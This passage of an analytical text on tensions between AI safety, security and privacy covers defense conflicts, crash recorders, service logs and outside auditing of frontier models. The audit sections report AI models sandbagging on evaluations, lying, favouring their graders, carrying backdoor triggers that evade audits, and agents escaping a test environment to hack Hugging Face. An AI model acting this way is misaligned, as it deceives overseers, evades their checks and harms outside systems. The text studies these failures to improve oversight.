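2. If they do, check whether the second changes the whole model or dataset. If so, predict a conflict, because it may overwrite the first. Otherwise, predict that they are compatible.
3. For defenses at different stages, check whether the earlier one relies on a weakness in the model. If not, predict that they are compatible.
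4. If it does, check whether the later defense removes that weakness. If so, predict a conflict. Otherwise, predict that they are compatible.

A watermark added before training often works as a backdoor, and pruning after training removes backdoors, so Def\Con predicts that the two defenses will conflict. In a test on face images, pruning reduced the watermark's accuracy from 100 percent to zero.

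Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a naive rule that two defenses are compatible only if they act at different stages. They scored both by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of compatible and conflicting pairs classified correctly. On eight pairs from earlier research, Def\Con scored 90 percent and the naive rule 40 percent. On 30 new pairs, Def\Con scored 81 percent and the naive rule 36 percent. Def\Con's score on the new pairs rose to 86 percent after tuning resolved one conflict.

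The naive rule is a weak standard, since calling every pair compatible would score 50 percent. The first test was also not fully independent, because Duddu and colleagues had used earlier research to refine Def\Con. In the second test, all five conflicts that Def\Con correctly predicted were between a watermark and a form of poison removal, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of conflict.

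Even after tuning, Def\Con missed two conflicts, one of which could matter for safety. Pruning an adversarially trained model reduced its accuracy on altered images from 77 to 46 percent for clothing and from 37 percent to zero for faces. Def\Con predicted no conflict because adversarial training doesn't rely on a weakness. Duddu and colleagues suspect pruning removed weights the model needed for robustness.

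Def\Con can also predict a conflict correctly but give the wrong reason for it. It predicts that watermarking and adversarial training will conflict because adversarial training will weaken the watermark. In Szyller and Asokan's experiments, the two did conflict, but the watermark survived and the model became less robust. An engineer who relied on Def\Con's explanation might check the watermark and overlook the loss of robustness, which could endanger passengers if the model is used in a vehicle.

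Def\Con doesn't measure how large a loss is or whether the model remains useful. It correctly predicts that private training and dataset inference are compatible, but Szyller and Asokan's private CIFAR-10 model classified only 38 percent of images correctly even before they combined it with dataset inference. Def\Con also doesn't check whether a defense creates a new risk. A developer who uses adversarial training alone has no second defense to compare it with, so the procedure can't detect the added risk of membership inference. Duddu and colleagues tested it mainly on two image datasets and left out pairs of defenses that both act during training, such as adversarial and private training.

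### When these conflicts affect safety

Watermarking and private training are both security measures, so a conflict between them is not a safety-security conflict. Adversarial training is harder to classify. In a photo-sorting app, it protects against manipulation that injures nobody, but in a car it helps satisfy a safety requirement, because a misread stop sign can cause a crash.

For robustness and privacy to conflict, the training data must also be sensitive and an attacker must be able to reach the model. A hospital's diagnostic model could meet both conditions if outside clinics can query it. A car's sign detector may not, because learning that a photograph of a public stop sign was in the training data usually harms nobody. Szyller and Asokan point out that some threats don't apply to systems without an interface for outside users.

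For the sign detector, the watermark is a greater concern. A carmaker might pay a company to train the detector, and that company might embed a watermark to catch customers who share the model. If the watermark makes the detector less robust, it protects the company's property but makes passengers less safe. As in the Facebook outage, the conflict is with one particular security measure, because the company could protect its model in other ways. The company should at least tell the carmaker about the watermark, so that the carmaker can test the finished detector for robustness.

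Deleting outliers can remove rare, genuine examples that a model needs for safety along with the poisoned data. Suppose 200 of a pedestrian detector's 100,000 training images show people in wheelchairs, and a filter deletes the most unusual 0.5 percent of images. It could delete all 200, making the detector harder to poison but more likely to miss a wheelchair user. Keeping every unusual image would leave the poison in. Since the filter flags only 500 images, people can review them and restore the genuine ones, although they may miss poison that looks like an ordinary photograph.

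## Safety records and data minimization

A pedestrian detector that has lost its training examples of wheelchair users may run for months before a wheelchair user appears on the road. If it fails to detect that person, engineers need the car's record to find out why. But a detailed record also shows where passengers went and who was walking past, so protecting privacy means keeping less data and deleting it sooner.

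### What investigators need and what privacy allows

Suppose an automated car hits a pedestrian at night. The camera may have recorded only glare, the perception model may have classified a clear image of a person as a shadow, or the planner may have braked too late for someone the model had recognized. Each fault needs a different repair, so investigators have to reconstruct what the system sensed, decided and did.

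Under the principle of **data minimization**, an organization may keep only the personal data that a stated purpose needs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires such data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Together with the GDPR's related rules on purpose and storage, this raises three questions:

- **Purpose.** What is the data for? "To establish why this car crashed" is specific enough to test, but "to improve our services" would justify keeping almost anything.
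- **Necessity.** Would less data be enough? If speed and braking settle the matter, nobody needs a recording of the passengers' conversation.
- **Retention.** How long does the purpose last? Data kept for an investigation should go once the investigation and any court case are over.

Data minimization allows crash records. It also requires data to be "adequate", and a record with too little detail to explain a crash isn't. Investigators need data from the seconds before a crash, but nobody knows in advance when one will happen. A car therefore has to record every trip, although almost none of that data will ever help explain a crash.

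Regulators of automated driving want the same device to keep safety records and protect personal information. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, technical advice for Britain, lists keeping data for a defined period, giving authorized parties access to it, preventing tampering, and protecting personal information.

### Twenty seconds before a crash

An **event data recorder** saves vehicle data from the seconds around a crash. US rules don't require carmakers to install one, but according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), an estimated 99.5 percent of light vehicles from model year 2021 have one that meets the federal standard. The device holds readings in a **rolling buffer**, temporary memory in which new readings replace the oldest. After a severe enough crash, it copies the buffer into permanent memory, using power from a capacitor in case the crash has cut off the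 battery.

The 2024 rule lengthened the recording of three mandatory signals (speed, throttle and braking) and four optional ones (engine speed, anti-lock braking, stability control and steering).

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time recorded before the crash | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Samples per second | 2 | 10 |
| Samples per signal | 10 | 200 |
| Distance between samples at 20 meters per second | 10 m | 2 m |
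| Chance that a 0.3-second tap on the brake falls between samples | 40% | 0% |

Carmakers originally had until September 2027 to comply. They objected that some recorders would need more memory and larger capacitors, and in May 2026 NHTSA gave them more time. Under its *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a quarter of each large manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031.

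The choice of 20 seconds shows how a regulator can test how much data is necessary. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that five-second recordings missed the start of the driver's steering in 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which a car left the road. They then used data from instrumented cars to measure how long drivers' pre-crash actions last. Twenty seconds covered the whole sequence in 90 percent of cases. Intersection crashes are the main reason for that length, and 12.3 seconds would be enough for rear-end and road-departure crashes. A strict reading of data minimization might therefore allow 20 seconds only for intersection crashes. But the recorder would then have to detect that the car was at an intersection, and recording the car's location would intrude more on the driver than eight extra seconds of speed and braking data.

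The engineering society SAE objected that the study measured how long drivers act and didn't show that longer recordings help establish causes. NHTSA replied that driver error often causes crashes, so investigators need to see the driver's actions. That reply is reasonable for human drivers but doesn't help much when software is driving.

Two hundred samples per signal can show that a car began to brake 0.4 seconds before impact, but not why a perception model missed the pedestrian, because none of the seven signals describes what was in front of the car. The US accident investigation agency, NTSB, told NHTSA that understanding crashes involving driver-assistance systems would require more kinds of data. NHTSA considered this outside the scope of the rule and left it for possible later rulemaking.

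The recorder may also save nothing to permanent memory when a car hits a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian dies, unless the manufacturer chose a more sensitive trigger than the federal one. The federal trigger is an airbag deployment or a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. A 2,000-kilogram car that hits a 70-kilogram person at 30 km/h loses only about 1 km/h from the impact and roughly another 5 km/h from hard braking in that time.

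### Europe's anonymous recorders

The EU has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. Its General Safety Regulation of 2019 attaches conditions that the US rules lack. The recorder must work in a "closed loop", meaning it overwrites old data and doesn't allow anyone to identify the vehicle or its holder. The data must be anonymous and protected against manipulation, and national authorities may use it only for accident research and analysis. The technical details come from UN Regulation 160, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The regulation leaves out the vehicle identification number, location, driver information, date and time.

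Anonymity protects people mainly after the data has left the car, for instance when researchers pool thousands of records or a thief copies them. It does little for a driver when the investigator has the wrecked car and can read its license plate. The missing clock time also makes the crash harder to investigate. NHTSA expects longer recordings to help show whether a driver ran a red light, but matching a record to the traffic signal's log requires knowing when the crash happened. An investigator with an anonymous record has to estimate this from other evidence, such as the time of an emergency call.

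The European Commission's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require a second record, a log of what the driving system did, including when it switched on or off, requested help from a remote operator, detected a collision, failed, or began a minimal risk maneuver. Each entry includes the reason, the date, the GPS position and the time to the nearest second, and the log must identify the software version. The rules limit routine data by requiring the log to keep most lane changes only if they occurred within 30 seconds before a collision, an emergency maneuver or a similar event.

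The log therefore contains the date and location that the crash recorder must leave out. The Commission resolves this by having them removed when somebody reads log entries together with the crash recorder's data. For example, the combined record shows that the system began an emergency maneuver 3 seconds before the crash trigger, but not that this happened at 17:42:10 on a certain day. Investigators can still see the order of events but need separate authority to find out the date and location.

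The rules recommend space for 2,500 timestamps, which they equate with six months of use, or about 14 a day. A robotaxi that logged 50 events a day would start overwriting them after 50 days. The log also lists only collisions that the system detected, a limitation that matters more for a learned component. If the perception model doesn't detect that the vehicle has hit somebody, there may be no collision entry.

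### Images around the crash

The UN regulation on automated driving also requires vehicles to have a data storage system that makes safety-relevant data available for oversight, according to UN News (2026). Countries have until late January 2027 to object to the regulation. Draft guidance summarized by GlobalAutoRegs describes storing both time-stamped events, much like the EU log, and a continuous record of vehicle motion and sensor information around triggering events such as collisions. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the responsible working group agreed in April 2026 to make visual images mandatory from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after the trigger.

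Images take up far more space than the signals in a crash recorder. A camera that takes ten two-megapixel color images a second produces 840 megabytes in 14 seconds, or about 17 megabytes after fifty-fold compression. The seven signals, with 200 samples each, together take up about 3 kilobytes if each sample is two bytes. The compressed images are roughly 6,000 times as large, and unlike the signals, they can show the faces of people on the sidewalk.

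Saved camera images let investigators see whether the pedestrian was visible. If the car also kept its other sensor data and the exact software version, engineers can run the same model on the same inputs and check whether it missed the pedestrian or detected one with low confidence. This may not reproduce the failure perfectly. Compression can change what the model detects, and many perception systems track objects over time, so their output may depend on images from before the recording began. Saving the model's list of detected objects avoids both problems and takes little space, but investigators still need the images to check whether the list was right.

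Data protection authorities may judge such recordings by how much a car relies on cameras. According to Out-Law, the authority in the German state of Baden-Württemberg asked whether the GDPR applied at all to the data from one automated driving system, and considered that if it did, legitimate interests outweighed any minor intrusion. But the authority suggested that it would probably assess vehicles differently if they rely on cameras alone to observe their surroundings.

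Video recorded for safety is also requested for other purposes. Waymo tells police that it may hand over vehicle data in response to a search warrant or subpoena. A robotaxi's video might help solve a burglary on a street it drove down. That could be a good use of the video, but it isn't the purpose that justified recording it. Keeping video for less time reduces how much is available to request.

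### The Cruise video

In the October 2023 Cruise crash, the car recorded video of itself dragging a pedestrian, but the regulator did not learn of the dragging at first. According to the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles acted against Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused the video before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to officials but that connection problems probably interfered in some meetings. The staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

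The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, about three weeks after the crash. An engineering firm's review later found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact and therefore tried to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change how they respond after a collision. A regulator that saw only the first stop would have thought the car braked for a person thrown into its path and behaved correctly. It would not have seen the attempt to pull over, which revealed a dangerous fault in software that other cars also used.

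Data minimization didn't cause this failure, since Cruise still had the video and the purpose of showing it to the regulator was clear. A law that only required the car to record more would not have helped. The regulator needed a way to tell that what it had seen was incomplete, and a small amount of data could have provided one. Ten speed readings a second for one minute after the crash, or 600 numbers, would have shown the car stop, move 20 feet and stop again, without showing the injured pedestrian. The US crash recorder rule wouldn't have captured this movement, because the 20 seconds of data it requires all come before the crash. Images that end 7 seconds after the trigger could also miss it if a car waited longer before moving, unless the movement triggered a new recording.

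### California's targeted reports

California's April 2026 regulations require companies to report particular events instead of handing over continuous records. These reports replace "disengagement reports", which listed occasions when a test car's automation failed or a person had to take over.

When a car is immobilized, the company must report how long it was stuck, the speed limit, what the company tried before sending someone, whether the car stopped on rail tracks, whether it interfered with emergency services, and whether several of the company's cars got stuck at once. None of this identifies a passenger. These reports would have let the DMV recognize the pattern of the December 2025 blackout, but they omit the signals and remote requests that explain why the cars waited.

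Hard braking is reportable for companies testing their cars if all of the following hold:

- the car brakes at more than 5 meters per second squared for at least half a second;
- it loses at least 3 meters per second of speed;
- the speed limit is 35 mph or higher.

The report includes the location, the loss of speed and the type of object the car perceived. The object type is a good example of minimization, because one word gives information about the perception model that 200 samples of braking can't. If a company's cars keep braking for "pedestrians" on a highway, the DMV has reason to suspect false detections. It can't confirm them from the reports alone, because the field records only what the model perceived.

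The thresholds also exclude brief errors. A car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared for 0.3 seconds slows by only 2.4 meters per second, so the company needn't report it. Many of the phantom obstacles in the LiDAR simulations described earlier lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Lower thresholds would catch more of them but also produce more reports of ordinary braking.

After a police officer issues a notice of noncompliance for a suspected traffic violation, the DMV may also request video from the start of the stop and data on the car's speed, braking and steering. The company has 72 hours to pass on an ordinary notice to the DMV. If it routinely deleted video after two days, it could meet that deadline but no longer have the video when the DMV requested it, so it has to preserve the video as soon as it receives a notice.

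Reports can also lapse for reasons unrelated to privacy. In March 2026, NHTSA (2026) proposed extending its incident reporting for automated driving by three years and cutting some requirements to reduce the burden on companies. California will keep requiring crash reports in the federal format even if the federal government stops requiring them.

### Logs of AI services

A service that screens job applicants or skin lesions has no crash to trigger a recording, and its mistakes may come to light months later. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, therefore requires **high-risk** AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The logs must help to identify risks and to monitor the system in use. Both the provider and the organization that uses the system must keep the logs under their control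 for a period suited to the purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. (Cars mostly fall outside these articles because they have their own approval rules.)

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but a hospital that wants to keep its skin classifier's logs for five years has to explain why it needs them after the first six months. It may have a good reason, because a missed melanoma can take years to become obvious.

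These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would postpone them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The omnibus has since entered into force, according to a headline listed in ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

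The Act mostly lets providers decide what an entry contains, so a log need not copy every input. The hospital could record the time, the model version, the score, the name of the reviewing physician and a reference to the image in the patient's file. An investigator could then retrieve the image and run the same version of the model on it. The log would reveal much less if stolen, but the method fails if the hospital has deleted the image or the provider has discarded the old model.

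Providers of language models keep records mainly to detect abuse. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept developers' prompts and the models' answers for up to 30 days for this purpose, but approved customers could arrange **zero data retention**, under which it didn't store them. Hospitals and law firms have reason to want this because they handle confidential information. However, deleting records limits a provider's ability to investigate past misuse. If it discovers on day 90 that an account has been asking for help with an attack since day 1, it can review only the last 30 days of requests under a 30-day policy, and none under zero retention.

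Abuse that only shows up across many requests is even harder to find. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic accused Chinese developers of using to copy Claude averaged only about 700 exchanges each. A check that examines each request without keeping a record can refuse an obviously dangerous question, but it can't detect thousands of accounts sending variations of the same harmless one. One compromise is to delete the text and keep the result of an automated safety check, as Anthropic did for zero-retention customers in 2025. The provider can then count how often an account triggers the check, but without the text it can't determine whether the check was right. This matters to a hospital whose ordinary questions about overdoses repeatedly trigger it.

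### Logs as a target

A log puts in one place information that an attacker would otherwise have to gather piece by piece. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys for other systems. Logging such keys can endanger safety as well as privacy, since an attacker with the right key may be able to control the system that the log was meant to make safer.

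A stolen log of inputs and confidence scores also helps the thief copy the model. A hospital that screens 5,000 images a day logs as many scores in less than three days as Tramèr and colleagues needed to copy a small neural network. The thief can't choose the inputs, so they would probably need more of them, but they wouldn't face a query limit.

Attackers may want to change a record instead of reading it. In comments to NHTSA, a group from the engineering association IEEE warned that someone could use a car's diagnostic port after a crash to delete or copy the recorder's data. It proposed locking the data with encrypted digital keys so that only the owner and anyone with a legal right of access could open it. This would serve both safety and privacy by preserving evidence for investigators and protecting drivers' data from copying. Break-glass logs in hospitals need similar protection, because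 they don't deter staff who can edit them.

Courts can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The obligation lasted until September. It did not cover customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI did not store their conversations.

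### What each remedy hides

Engineers have several ways to make records less intrusive. Each removes something that an investigator might need:

| Remedy | How it limits the data | What an investigator may be unable to find |
|---|---|---|
| Event trigger | Saves data only after a crash or similar event | Near misses, and impacts too light to set it off |
| Rolling buffer | Overwrites data after seconds or minutes | A cause that began earlier |
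| On-device storage | Keeps data off the company's servers | Anything, if the device burns; patterns across a fleet |
| Pseudonyms | Replace names with codes | Whom to interview; repeated faults, if the codes change |
| Split keys | Require several parties to unlock the data | Anything, if too few of them cooperate |
| Expiry | Deletes data on a fixed date | The cause of harm discovered later |
| Aggregate analysis | Keeps only counts and summaries | What happened in one particular case |

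**Event triggers and rolling buffers** work well together for crashes, because the car discards recordings of uneventful trips within seconds. Their main weakness is near misses. If a flaw in a detector causes 100 near misses for every crash, engineers who receive only crash records won't learn of it until somebody gets hurt. In March 2026 the UN working group was still discussing what counts as a near miss and how much recording them would improve safety, according to notes summarized by GlobalAutoRegs. A sensible compromise would be to save speed, distance and the type of object for a near miss, and to save images only for a collision.

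**On-device storage** keeps a thief who breaks into the company's servers from getting every car's data, but a fire can destroy the only copy. The same group had not decided whether to require fire-resistant storage when it met in February 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft UN guidance accepts data stored on or off the vehicle as long as authorized people can retrieve it. A car could therefore upload an encrypted copy of the crash data after a crash and keep everything else on board.

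Pseudonyms protect location data poorly. In a study of 1.5 million mobile phone users, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them. Giving each car a new code every day makes people harder to single out, but an engineer then can't see that the same car braked without cause on Monday and again on Thursday, which might point to a faulty sensor.

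**Split keys** address the problem in the Cruise case more directly. The car encrypts its recording, and software divides the key among the company, the regulator and a court so that any two can reconstruct it. For example, the key can be the point where a secret line crosses the vertical axis, with each party given its own point elsewhere on the line. Any two parties can draw the line and find the key, but one point alone reveals nothing about it. Real systems do this with a special kind of arithmetic on whole numbers. The regulator could then see the full video with a court's help, even if the company refused, but could not watch recordings of ordinary trips on its own.

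Requiring all three parties would protect privacy better, but it would let any one of them block an investigation. It would also make accidental loss more likely. If each party independently has a 1 percent chance of losing its share, a scheme that needs all three shares fails about 3 percent of the time, while one that needs any two fails about 0.03 percent of the time. A split key can't restore footage that the car never recorded or that the company deleted before anyone asked for it.

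How long a safety record is kept should depend on how long a failure usually takes to surface. A few days may be enough for a minor traffic violation, but a medical log may have to be kept for years. Where most problems appear early, an organization can delete detailed data first and keep a brief record for longer. For the skin classifier, that could mean deleting copies of images after six months while keeping the score, the model version and the reference to the patient's file.

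Aggregate analysis is useful for problems that affect many people. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a language model summarizes conversations, groups similar ones and shows human analysts only the groups, omitting any below a minimum size. It found a network of accounts producing spam whose individual conversations looked harmless. The minimum size protects the privacy of users with unusual problems, but it also hides rare failures. If analysts can see only groups of at least 50 users, they won't learn that a model has given 20 parents the wrong dose of a children's medicine.

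## Certification access and the secrecy of weights and training data

A service's logs can show that a model gave parents the wrong dose, but only afterward. To judge a model before its release, outsiders have to examine the model itself, and the more access they have, the more they could copy or leak. Theft of the weights would do the most damage, because anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer can't take the copy back.

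### Three readers

A certifier or regulator decides whether a product may go on sale, and the law can require that body to keep what it learns secret. An independent researcher looks for faults that others missed and wants to publish them. The public needs to know whether to trust the product, but attackers can read anything the public can.

| Reader | Evidence needed | What disclosure risks |
|---|---|---|
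| Certifier or regulator | Full test results and a description of the training data; for some questions, activations or permission to retrain the model | A break-in at the certifier; exposure of people in the data |
| Independent researcher | Freedom to design new tests and repeat old ones; sometimes activations | Copying; trade secrets reaching a rival |
| The public | A summary of the results and a way to tell which version they apply to | Easier attacks, if the summary describes a weakness nobody has fixed |

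**Activations** are the numbers that a network's neurons produce while it processes an input. None of the parties in the table needs to keep a copy of the weights. Access to the weights matters because it makes experiments possible. Reading millions of weights wouldn't tell the certifier of a pedestrian detector how often it misses wheelchair users at night.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With **black-box** access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the answers. **Grey-box** access adds token probabilities, some activations and limited retraining. **White-box** access covers all activations and gradients, and any kind of retraining. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that anything beyond black-box access was still rare and depended on the developer's discretion.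 The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week at most in 2025.

### Are queries enough?

The argument that they are too weak for a serious audit has four premises:

1. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.
2. A model may behave differently when someone is testing it.
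3. A dishonest developer may send the auditor answers that the model didn't give.
4. Access to the model's internals reveals problems that queries miss.

An auditor who tests a model with typical requests can miss a backdoor that would be triggered many times a day in use. Suppose the trigger is a phrase that occurs in 1 of every 10 million requests. An auditor who sends 100,000 requests has about a 1 percent chance of encountering it, while a service that receives a billion requests a day would encounter it about 100 times daily.

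UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the second premise in a contest between two of its teams. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged (deliberately did badly on evaluations), and the other team tried to identify which ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but retraining on a single correct demonstration did. Retraining also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score afterward doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging, though it gives the auditor a better estimate of what the model can do.

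Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much internal access helps with three audit tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network as a detector at different levels of access. They scored two of the tasks by the probability that the detector ranks a bad answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

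In the first of these two tasks, which bears on the third premise, the detector had to notice when a developer passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. With only the model's yes-or-no answers, it did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Access to scores and activations raised the average to about 0.69. That is an improvement but not a dependable test, and a determined developer might also fake the activations.

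The other task was to detect lies by four language models:

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations from one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

One layer provided nearly all the benefit, so a developer could expose that layer alone and keep the others secret. But even with all the layers and the most data, the detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies they had not been trained to recognize, and an auditor can't know in advance which kind a new model will produce.

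In the third task, estimating whether a classifier favored one group of people over another, internal access reduced the average error by at most 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by up to 0.10 when the detector was large enough. This makes sense because the bias appears in the answers. The fourth premise therefore holds for deception and hidden abilities but is weak for failures that show up in ordinary answers, such as a skin classifier that does worse on dark skin.

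Some researchers also want to inspect the training run. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a proposal to do this by the evaluation company Apollo Research, which argues that deceptive behavior could appear midway through training and become invisible by the end. Apollo tested saved versions of an OpenAI model in a scenario about breaking promises. A late version sided with whoever was grading it, against its developer's wishes, 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier one. Because the behavior increased during training, testing the late version alone would have caught it, so the case for inspecting earlier versions remains mostly theoretical.

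The main reply to this argument is that an auditor can have deep access without possessing the model. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor retrain a copy or run a detector there. The developer still has to limit what the auditor exports, because someone with enough raw activations can solve for the weights between two layers, much as an attacker can solve for the parameters of a logistic regression from its exact scores. This risk is small if the auditor exports only the detector's verdicts. The reply convincingly addresses the concern about copying, but the developer would still control the audit.

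### Who controls the supervised access?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13.

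The redactions seem to have limited the investigation less than its scope did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. But according to MINT Research, the agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training. The researchers could reconstruct how the agents coordinated from about 1,300 transcripts, but not why the model was willing to do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models and analyze the training data.

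Companies and evaluators also disagree about publication. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed editorial independence for outside evaluators. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings could reveal trade secrets. They also worried that evaluators working inside a company could take proprietary information to its rivals. Proposed safeguards included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

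These safeguards address leaks to rivals, but a harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. If a new training method taught a model to cheat, rivals would want to know the method, and the public would need it explained. METR's statement about redactions is a useful partial remedy, because an evaluator who may always say whether a deletion affects the conclusions can warn readers without revealing the secret.

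### Theft is getting easier

Auditors are also targets for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker got into a researcher's application, which had failed open when a fault silently disabled its login check. The attacker stole a key to publicly available models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to phish its staff. A separate bug had left some data from nonpublic models accessible, though METR found no sign that the attackers had read it.

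Neither incident involved weights, but both show why developers hesitate to share them. Suppose every organization that holds a model's weights has a 1 percent chance of having them stolen each year. If the developer gives copies to five auditors, the chance of at least one theft rises from 1 percent to nearly 6 percent. Supervised access creates no additional copies that could be stolen.

AI models can also do more of an attacker's work. The attackers who probed METR in May relied heavily on AI agents to search for weaknesses, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without the company's knowledge, as Fortune reports. Skilled labor is a large part of the cost of a break-in, so automation makes it cheaper to attack many targets, including auditors, who usually have smaller security teams than developers.

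### What the law lets each reader see

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest access rights. It requires providers of high-risk systems to document each system's design, training data and tests. Authorities that police products on the market can get full access to the training and test data where they need it. They can demand source code only if they need it to check compliance and have found other methods insufficient. Outside bodies that certify systems before sale can examine the trained model and its parameters only under similar conditions.

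The Act requires everyone given access to keep trade secrets confidential, protect the data against attack and delete it when they no longer need it. Requesting the least intrusive evidence first is a sensible way to limit the conflict, but it is largely untried because the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, the public gets a summary of the training content, and authorities can request fuller documentation. Independent researchers have no comparable right of access unless the European Commission appoints them to evaluate a model.

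California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years so that it can be checked later. The law requires them to report theft of weights only if it results in death or injury, and Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger mandatory reporting. Illinois will go further by requiring the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries.

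A company reporting an automated-driving crash in the US can claim that three items are confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA receives all three, but the public file omits them if the company makes the claim. An outside researcher can then count the company's crashes but can't tell whether an update fixed the cause. The software version seems the hardest of the three to defend as a secret, since a rival could learn almost nothing from it about how the software works.

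The sharpest dispute concerns pre-release testing by the US government. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 directed national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. The order also called for a framework for developers to voluntarily give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The administration finalized the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

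The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the text. In October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, and argued that it could not release any part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September.

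Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to score just below the threshold. That doesn't justify keeping secret the legal authority for the reviews, the deadlines or how the government chooses who gets early access. These details matter more if the system isn't really voluntary. Reddy points out that within weeks the government had used it to shape the release of two leading models, and the think tank Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls it voluntary in name only. As with the Facebook outage, the security measure seems to block more than security requires.

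### Testing a model nobody hands over

Three techniques let an auditor test a model without receiving it.

A **cryptographic commitment** is a short fingerprint of a file. The developer runs the weights and a secret random number through a hash function, which returns a string of perhaps 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and nobody can feasibly recover the weights from the string or find another model that produces the same one. The developer can publish the string without revealing the model, but can't later substitute a different model.

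**Attested secure hardware** runs software in encrypted memory that, as Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains, even the machine's operating system can't read. The chip contains a private key, which NVIDIA builds into its processors at the factory, and uses it to sign a report of the software it has loaded. A remote user can check this report, called an attestation, before sending any secrets.

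A **zero-knowledge proof** is mathematical evidence that a committed model produced a certain output from a certain input. It reveals nothing else about the weights and doesn't rely on trustworthy hardware. However, the developer has to run the model to make the proof, so the developer sees the auditor's questions and could train the next version on them. Secure hardware can hide both the weights and the questions.

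Suppose an auditor wants to ask a developer's model 1,000 secret questions about dangerous topics. An audit in secure hardware could work like this:

1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights, and the auditor publishes one of the questions. Neither can now change them unnoticed.
2. Both sides inspect and approve a program that runs the model, grades the answers and releases only a score.
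3. The secure hardware loads the program and signs an attestation. Both sides check that the attestation matches the program they approved.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted questions. Only the program inside the hardware can decrypt them.
5. The program recomputes both fingerprints and stops if either is wrong. Otherwise it asks the questions and finds, say, 37 harmful answers.
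6. The program signs a statement containing both fingerprints, its own fingerprint and the score of 37 out of 1,000, and then erases the rest.
7. Anyone can check the signature. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes listing such results in a public registry.

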